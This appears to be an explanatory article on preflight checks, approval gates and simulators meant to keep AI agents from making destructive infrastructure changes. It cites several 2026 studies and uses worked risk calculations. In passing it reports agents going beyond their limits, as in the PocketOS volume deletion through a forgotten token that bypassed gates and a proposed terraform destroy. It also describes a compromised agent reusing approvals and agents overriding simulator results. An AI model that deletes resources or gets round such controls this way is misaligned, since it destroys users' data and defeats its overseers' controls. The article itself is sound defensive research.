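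A saved Terraform plan ties the approval to specific changes, and Terraform won't apply the plan if another operation has since changed the state file. But Terraform doesn't check the real resources again before applying it, so it can miss a change someone made by hand in the cloud console. A saved plan also wouldn't have been enough at DataTalks.Club, because the wrong state file was already in place before Claude Code proposed `terraform destroy`.

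**Single-use grants.** *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) addresses agents that make a request different from the one approved, or use an approval twice. In its example, an agent has approval to drain a test machine (take it out of service) but presents that approval in a request to drain a production database machine.

KedgeFlow turns each approval into a signed grant for one action on one target with exact parameters, including the version that the target should have. The agent has no credentials for the target and has to send its request and the grant to a gateway. The gateway then does the following:

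1. It confirms that the request matches the grant in every parameter.
2. It marks the grant as used in a database that all the gateways share.
3. It obtains a credential for the target.
4. It checks again that the current policy still permits the action.
5. It sends the request, and the target compares the version before making the change.

Step 2 has to be an indivisible operation. If two copies of an agent present the same grant at the same moment, both might pass a simple check that it is unused, but only one can succeed in marking it as used.

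If the reply to a request is lost, the grant still counts as used. The gateway records the outcome as unknown and doesn't retry, because the request may have worked. This prevents a duplicate change, but someone has to find out what happened before the agent can continue.

| Test of KedgeFlow | Result |
|---|---|
| 6,560 simultaneous attempts to use 82 allowances | One success for each allowance |
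| Target or parameters changed after approval | Refused, with the grant still unused |
| 32 simultaneous requests with one grant | One change |
| A second request after a lost reply | Refused, so only the first made a change |
| A harmful action that the policy allowed | The change went ahead |

In He and Yu's tests, the mechanism worked as designed on a small scale. They ran everything on one computer with a mock target and artificial logins, and used a script to simulate the compromised agent. They did not test real cloud services, crashes or setups with several machines.

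The last row shows the limit of any such mechanism. KedgeFlow ensures that the executed action is the approved one, even if the approved action is a bad one. It also treats each grant separately. Suppose a service has three machines and needs two of them. Two agents could each hold a valid grant to drain a different machine, and together they would bring the service down. To prevent this, the target would have to check at each change that enough machines would remain, which it can't determine from the version of a single machine.

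### What enforcement costs

**False blocks.** A gate that blocks legitimate actions makes the agent less useful, and users may turn it off. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) tested a gate on an agent's network connections. Agents completed the permitted task in 71.1% of runs with the gate, 67.1% with no gate, and 76.7% with a plain list of allowed addresses. The gate evidently didn't interfere much, at least on those tasks.

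An administrator can check for bad rules before enabling them. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, replays the calls from earlier successful runs and flags any rule that would refuse at least 90% of the calls to its tool. In one set of tasks, this flagged a draft rule that defeated its own purpose. A rule that wrongly blocks half of the calls would fall below the threshold, so the administrator should also review rules with lower refusal rates.

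An agent can recover from a refusal more easily if it gets a reason. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) returns the rule that the agent's call seems to break, and the agent can correct the call or submit it again. After a second refusal, the gate instructs the agent to reply to the user instead. A related gate uses a model to judge whether the user requested the change at all, which permission checks and dry runs can't determine. It blocks the change only when the model estimates a chance of 5% or less that the user requested it or that an error message requires it. This low threshold should keep false blocks rare, but it will also let through many doubtful cases.

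Policy checks are fast. OpenKedge's took 11 milliseconds on average, though looking up dependencies would presumably take longer. Human approval is much slower, and the system can change in the meantime, so a harness that asks for approval should repeat its checks afterwards.

A gate can also stop all work when it breaks. KedgeFlow can't send new requests while its shared database is down. This is safer for deletions, but it could be bad for an agent trying to repair an outage.

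These checks can need extra permissions. ARBITER has to read quotas and disruption budgets, and OpenKedge has to read the connections and traffic of much of an AWS account. Giving these permissions to the gate is better than giving them to the agent, but a gate that can read this much and also holds the credentials for making changes is a very attractive target. According to He and Yu, KedgeFlow's guarantees no longer hold if an attacker takes over the component that issues the grants.

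Some actions never reach a permission check, or reach one that can't interpret them. *AEGIS* (2026), a gateway for agents' tool calls, compares each request with a stored description of the tool. If it has no description, it treats the request as outside its policy and doesn't check it against the limits, so a newly added tool starts out unrestricted. Blocking unknown tools by default would be safer, but it would also block more legitimate requests.

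The PocketOS deletion would have been hard to catch for a similar reason. The agent sent the request directly to Railway, so a gate on the approved infrastructure tools would never have received it. The gate in *RuntimeTickets* controls the agent's only network route, apart from its link to the model, and would have detected the connection to Railway. But it can't read encrypted requests, so it couldn't have told a deletion from a harmless lookup. A hook on shell commands might have caught the deletion if its policy covered direct calls to Railway.

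KedgeFlow's design avoids the problem only if the agent can't reach any credential that works without the gateway, so an administrator would have had to find the forgotten token before the agent did.

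## How far a passed check supports a prediction

A gate can ensure that a check runs before every action, but someone still has to decide how much to rely on a passed check. One way is to treat the result as evidence and calculate how much it should change the estimated risk of harm. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented because nobody seems to have measured the real values for agents.

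### What "allowed" does to the risk

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions in a year. Its credentials permit 800 of them, and 40 of those 800 (5%) would do harm, for instance by removing a disk that someone still needs. The other 200 would do no harm because the server would refuse them. Before any check, the chance that a proposed deletion does harm is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. After a correct "allowed", it is 40 in 800, or 5%:

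```
P(harm | allowed) = P(harm) / P(allowed) = 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05
```

P(allowed) can't be more than 1, so a correct "allowed" never lowers the risk. It only rules out a refusal by the server. How much the risk rises depends on how often the server refuses. If the agent's credentials permitted 99% of its proposals, the risk would rise from 4.95% to 5%, so the agent would learn almost nothing from the check. The PocketOS token was probably close to this case.

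A "denied" result eliminates the risk only if the denial is correct and no other program causes the harm using its own credentials. In the Kubernetes example, the agent had received two correct denials, but the data could still disappear when the agent deleted `old-reports`.

Permission checks are worth having because they stop an agent from starting a job it can't finish, but a passed check is not evidence that an action is safe.

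### What a clean preview does

Now suppose the agent previews each of the 800 permitted deletions, and someone who reads the previews flags 60% of the harmful deletions and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Result | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 76 | 100 | 24% |
| Clean | 16 | 684 | 700 | 2.3% |
| All | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

A clean preview lowers the risk that a deletion is harmful from 5% to about 2.3%, because only 40% of harmful deletions produce a clean preview, compared with 90% of harmless ones. If the two rates were equal, a clean preview would not change the risk.

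The 60% is an average over different kinds of harm, which can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 40 harmful deletions do their damage in the changes that the preview lists, and the preview flags 23 of them. The other 10 do their damage afterwards, when a controller acts on the deletion or a nightly job fails. The preview has no information about that later damage, so it flags only one of the 10, the same 10% rate as for harmless deletions. The total is still 24 out of 40, but nine of the 16 harmful deletions that the preview does not flag are ones whose damage it cannot detect.

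If the agent then moves to a job where all the harm comes later, such as deleting old namespaces, the preview flags harmful and harmless deletions equally often, so a 5% risk stays at 5% after a clean result. An administrator who still used the 2.3% from last year's mixture would underestimate the risk by more than half.

Repeating the check doesn't reduce the risk either, because a second preview of an unchanged system gives the same result as the first. The risk is still 2.3%, and treating two clean previews as independent evidence would wrongly lower it to about 1%. Similarly, running both a dry run and a preview adds little if both stop before the controllers start work.

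### When a language model makes the prediction

When an operation has no dry run or preview, an agent can have a language model predict what the action would do. Researchers often call such a predictor a world model. In principle, it can also predict the later effects that a dry run leaves out.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurate these predictions are under generous conditions. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small simulated systems, such as one that manages mutual funds and one that handles mobile phone logins. For each call, the model received the system's full current state, the call itself, and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored state. A program then ran the real code and compared the results with the model's predictions.

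All seven models did almost perfectly when the call changed nothing, but when the call changed something, they predicted the new state correctly in only 10.0% to 23.0% of cases.

| Changes the call really made | State predicted correctly, worst to best model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% to 100% |
| 1 | 36% to 72% |
| 2 | 8% to 28% |
| 3 | 24% to 36% |
| 4 | 6% to 30% |
| 5 | 0% to 4% |
| 6 | 0% to 8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4% to 28% |

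The recovery in the last row comes from calls that make one simple change many times, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Turning on the models' reasoning modes hardly helped, with 19.0% to 24.7% correct across all state-changing calls.

The test is strict, since one wrong field makes the whole prediction wrong. On a call that confirms a login code and changes five fields, Qwen3.5 identified all five but gave a timestamp 34 seconds off. An error like that wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to delete a disk. But in the six models with published figures, values that exist only at run time, such as this timestamp, appear in at most 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so most of those failures have some other cause.

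The other failures matter more for a preflight check:

- Models left out side effects. When a call with three or more changes should have created a new record, such as a log entry, and the prediction was wrong, the new record was missing from it in 68% to 79% of cases.
- On many of the larger updates, models predicted no change at all.
- Models invented rules. One call added three wildlife sightings, which the tool accepted. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted a rejection because the sightings were duplicates within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 predicted a rejection because of invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were ordinary ones such as 38.75.

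If a model predicts a rejection that would not happen, that is a false "denied", the more dangerous of the two errors. A prediction of "no change" is weak evidence that an action is safe, because models also predict "no change" for some of the largest changes.

For four of the models, between 50% and 64% of the failed predictions with three or more changes still included exactly the right tool reply. An agent that read only the simulated reply, such as "marked as completed", would have had no sign that the predicted state was wrong.

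The models are a generation or so behind the best current ones, which may well do better. But an agent on a live cloud platform has neither the platform's code nor its full state. If it had both, it could run the code on a copy instead of predicting the result.

### Simulated tools that still help

A simulation can be wrong in its details and still improve an agent's plan. The simulator in *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets much less information than the models in EnvSimBench did. It receives a tool's schema (a description of its purpose, inputs and outputs), the user's task, and a running text summary of what earlier simulated calls did, but not the tool's code.

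The agent first tries its plan on Gecko. Fixed rules check the form of each call, and a language model checks whether the values make sense. For example, a tool that looks up share prices may need the ticker `AAPL`, but the rules alone would also accept "Apple Inc." because both are text. Gecko then makes up a plausible reply, updates its summary, and checks whether the plan completed the task. If not, the agent can revise the plan up to three times. The agent then does the task with the real tools, using the successful plan as guidance.

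In tests with three helper models, Gecko caught every error of form and 63% to 71% of the errors of meaning, and rejected no correct calls. Its final verdict was also fairly reliable, correctly identifying 91.3% of successful solutions and 87.5% of failed ones, compared with 96.7% and 87.5% when the judge used replies from the real tools.

These figures allow a calculation like the one for the preview, but with measured numbers. GPT-4o completed 61% of the same tasks without help, so its risk of failure was 39%. A verdict of "completed" from Gecko would lower that to about 8%. This is a good result for a check that touches no real system, but the 8% is only the risk of failing a benchmark task, and a plan that completes its task can also do harm.

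The gains in final scores were smaller but consistent. On a large benchmark of tool calls, GPT-4o rose from 76.9% to 84.6% and GPT-5.5 from 75.6% to 81.1%. On a customer service benchmark covering shops and airlines, GPT-5.5 rose from 85.5% to 87.9%.

That second benchmark has databases of bookings and flights that the simulator can't access. If Gecko had made up their contents, its replies could have differed greatly from the real data. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the agent use the real read-only tools during the rehearsal and simulated only the tools that make changes. The same division would suit infrastructure work, where an agent could look up a disk's actual tags, snapshots and attachments and predict only the effect of deleting it.

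Studies disagree on whether predicting the consequences of an agent's actions improves safety. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses such predictions to block or correct actions, and reports better results than reactive guardrails on two benchmarks for computer-use agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could consider them, and agents whose actions the predictions could block, and found inconsistent effects on safety. Predictions of dangerous outcomes were unreliable, particularly further into the future, where dry runs most need supplementing.

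Inaccurate predictions were only part of the explanation, because agents' decisions also don't always follow from the predictions. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found something similar when it offered agents a simulator as an optional tool. Many agents, especially the more capable ones, were reluctant to use it, and some overrode its results with their own confident reasoning.

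### Why a second model can repeat the mistake

Suppose the PocketOS agent really did assume that its deletion would affect only staging, and had first passed its plan to a simulator. The simulator would have received a plan to delete a volume in staging, and would very likely have predicted that a staging volume would disappear. The information that contradicted this prediction was in Railway's records, which neither model had checked.

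In the preview example, the simulator would have returned the same reassuring result whether or not the volume held production data, so its result couldn't change the estimated risk. A lookup, or a preview that showed which environment used the volume, would have returned different results in the two cases, because it reads the records of the system that holds the volume.

A dry run has the same advantage, because it checks the live system instead of relying on the planner's beliefs. It still depends on the agent's choice of target, so if the agent names the wrong disk, the dry run will check the wrong disk too.

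Using a different company's model as the simulator gives only limited protection, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. Exam questions are very different from infrastructure, but the EnvSimBench results also show models sharing an error. For a call that returned borrowed equipment, four models from four companies predicted the same new status, which was plausible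 but appears nowhere in the tool's code.

Experience with similar actions doesn't reliably fix this. In a case from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), a model had to predict the result of taking a bottle of soap out of a bin in a simulated house. It retrieved records of closely related actions and predicted success, but the command did nothing. The cause was specific to that command, and the records didn't show it.

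Song and Cai (2026) argue in *Ask the World Before Acting* that an agent can't reliably correct an outdated belief by reflection, because the evidence is in the environment. Their method, EnvProbe, scores each of the agent's beliefs by its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since the agent last checked it, and the agent's uncertainty about it. If the highest score passes a threshold, the agent looks up the true value for that belief before it continues. In three small simulated worlds, agents that did this ended with substantially more accurate beliefs than agents that didn't. The lookups always succeeded and returned the truth, but an agent with limited read permissions can't count on that.

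### When a check is worth running

Each check uses up time, quota or a user's patience, so an agent can't check everything. The standard rule is that a check is worth running only if some possible answer would change what the agent does next. If an agent will delete a temporary file whatever a preview shows, even an informative preview isn't worth running.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply this rule to agents that act on stored notes. Slightly simplified, their formula for the value of a check q is:

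```
VOI(q) = V(b) - ( λ × C(q) + E[ V(b after q) ] )
```

Here b is what the agent currently believes, and V is the expected loss from acting or holding back, whichever is lower. C(q) is the cost of the check, λ converts that cost into the same units as the loss, and E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by probability. The check is worth running if the result is positive. Wang and colleagues take the underlying theory from Ronald Howard, who published it in 1966.

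The earlier preview example illustrates this, again with invented costs. Leaving the disk in place costs 10 units, because it is still billed and someone has to look into it. The preview is free. Whether the preview has any value depends on what a harmful deletion would cost.

| Cost of a harmful deletion | Without a preview | After a clean preview | After a flag | Value of the preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
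| 20 | Delete | Delete | Delete | 0 |
| 100 | Delete | Delete | Hold back | 1.75 |
| 300 | Hold back | Delete | Hold back | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |

If a bad deletion loses 100 units, the agent without a preview deletes and expects to lose 5 units (5% of 100). With a preview, it holds back in the one case in eight that gets a flag, losing 10 units, and deletes in the other seven, with an expected loss of about 2.3 units each. The average loss is 3.25 units, so the preview saves 1.75. If a bad deletion loses 1,000 units, a 2.3% risk means an expected loss of about 23 units, which is more than the 10 lost by holding back. The agent should then hold back whatever the preview shows, or find a better check.

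Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. As the stakes rise, the best decision for the same belief can move from acting, to checking, to holding back without a check. Higher stakes don't always call for more checks, because a check that is too unreliable to justify the action has no value.

An agent shouldn't score a check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of an action the agent has already decided on, because that expected reduction is always zero. In the preview example, the risk is 24% after a flag and 2.3% after a clean result, and the weighted average of the two is the original 5%. The check helps only if the agent holds back after a flag.

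Sometimes two checks are useful only as a pair. For example, finding that a disk has a snapshot or that nothing has used it for a year may not be enough on its own to justify deleting the disk, but both findings together may be. A system that values checks one at a time would score each at zero and run neither. When Wang and colleagues let their system look two checks ahead, the share of safe actions it carried out rose from 17% to 100% in one configuration.

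AMV-Guard works out which stored facts an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and uses the formula to choose checks. In the paper's opening example, an agent has a shipping address that is sixty days old. It can reasonably use the address for some printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The researchers tested the system on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of phone and messaging tools, after secretly changing some of the facts.

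| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an action went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% |
| EnvProbe, adapted | 49.0% | 2.02 | 87.0% |
| Same information, no adaptation | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard cut the cost of checking by 33.9%, without letting through more harm, compared with a policy that had the same information but didn't adapt its checks to earlier answers. A policy that checked everything cost more and was less safe, presumably because some facts had no check, some checks gave wrong answers, and the policy didn't refrain from acting often enough.

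The zero covers only harms that the simulator scores, and the agent went ahead in fewer than half of the cases. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, a reduced version of the system let through harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and completed slightly fewer tasks than the policy that didn't adapt.

The zero also leaves out 40 of the 640 test cases, in which the agent had proposed the wrong action or misread the request. With those included, 7.0% of runs ended in harm. AMV-Guard can confirm that an address is current, but it isn't designed to check whether the user wanted the parcel sent.

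### Permission and intention

Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that no check can confirm that an action is what the user wanted, because intention has no formal definition to test against. A gate can test whether the action follows the rules, for example whether it stays under budget and touches only permitted files. That question has a yes-or-no answer, which a reviewer can later verify from the log. The only later evidence of whether the action matched the user's intention is the user's reaction, which partly depends on how things turned out. A user who doesn't complain may just have tolerated the result.

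Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to calling an agent's understanding of a request "verified". Their example is Verifiable Intent, a standard for purchases by agents that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. It ties a purchase cryptographically to an amount, a merchant and a period of time. They consider the engineering sound but the name misleading, since an agent can stay within all three limits and still buy the wrong item.

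The argument is most convincing for open-ended requests. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the storage", they may never have thought about last year's test results, so there may be no fact about whether they wanted them deleted. The argument is weaker for specific requests. A user who asked an agent to delete one of two disks with similar names had a particular one in mind and can usually confirm which if the agent asks.

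A rule check still removes one source of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 proposed deletions would do harm. Sixty of them would break a rule against touching anything with a production tag, and 40 would follow every rule but remove the wrong disk. A perfect check of the rule would block the 60, cutting harmful deletions from 100 to 40. This large improvement doesn't require anyone to define intention.

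Of the 940 deletions that pass the rule check, 40 (4.3%) are still harmful. If the harness labels these deletions "verified", a user may approve them without reading the disk's name, and the label could then cause more harm than the check prevented. The label "no rule broken" would be more accurate.

Bhatia and Neuman want systems to report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an estimate of how well the action matches the request. They would require a higher estimate for actions that are hard to reverse. They admit that nobody can properly calibrate such an estimate, because there is no record of true intentions to compare it with, but they argue that giving one is more honest than giving a guarantee. However, an uncalibrated "92% match" next to a delete button could mislead a user almost as badly as "verified", so for irreversible actions it may be better to show the exact target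 and ask the user to confirm.

Holding back can also do harm, which the formula for the value of a check includes and a simple gate leaves out. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat and then has to send documents to the letting agency. The agency's agent demands the user's full bank history, a security monitor correctly stops the exchange, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to send the documents. A preflight check before the payment wouldn't have helped, because the demand came later.

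Asking the user is also a check, subject to the same rule, and the only one discussed here that directly concerns the user's intention. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark that values each missing fact by how much it could change the best decision, so an agent gains nothing by asking about details that wouldn't affect its plan. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it requires from the user. In tests that included medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask. For the two disks with similar names, one question would establish which disk the user meant. Answering it would take a few seconds and could prevent the loss of a database.
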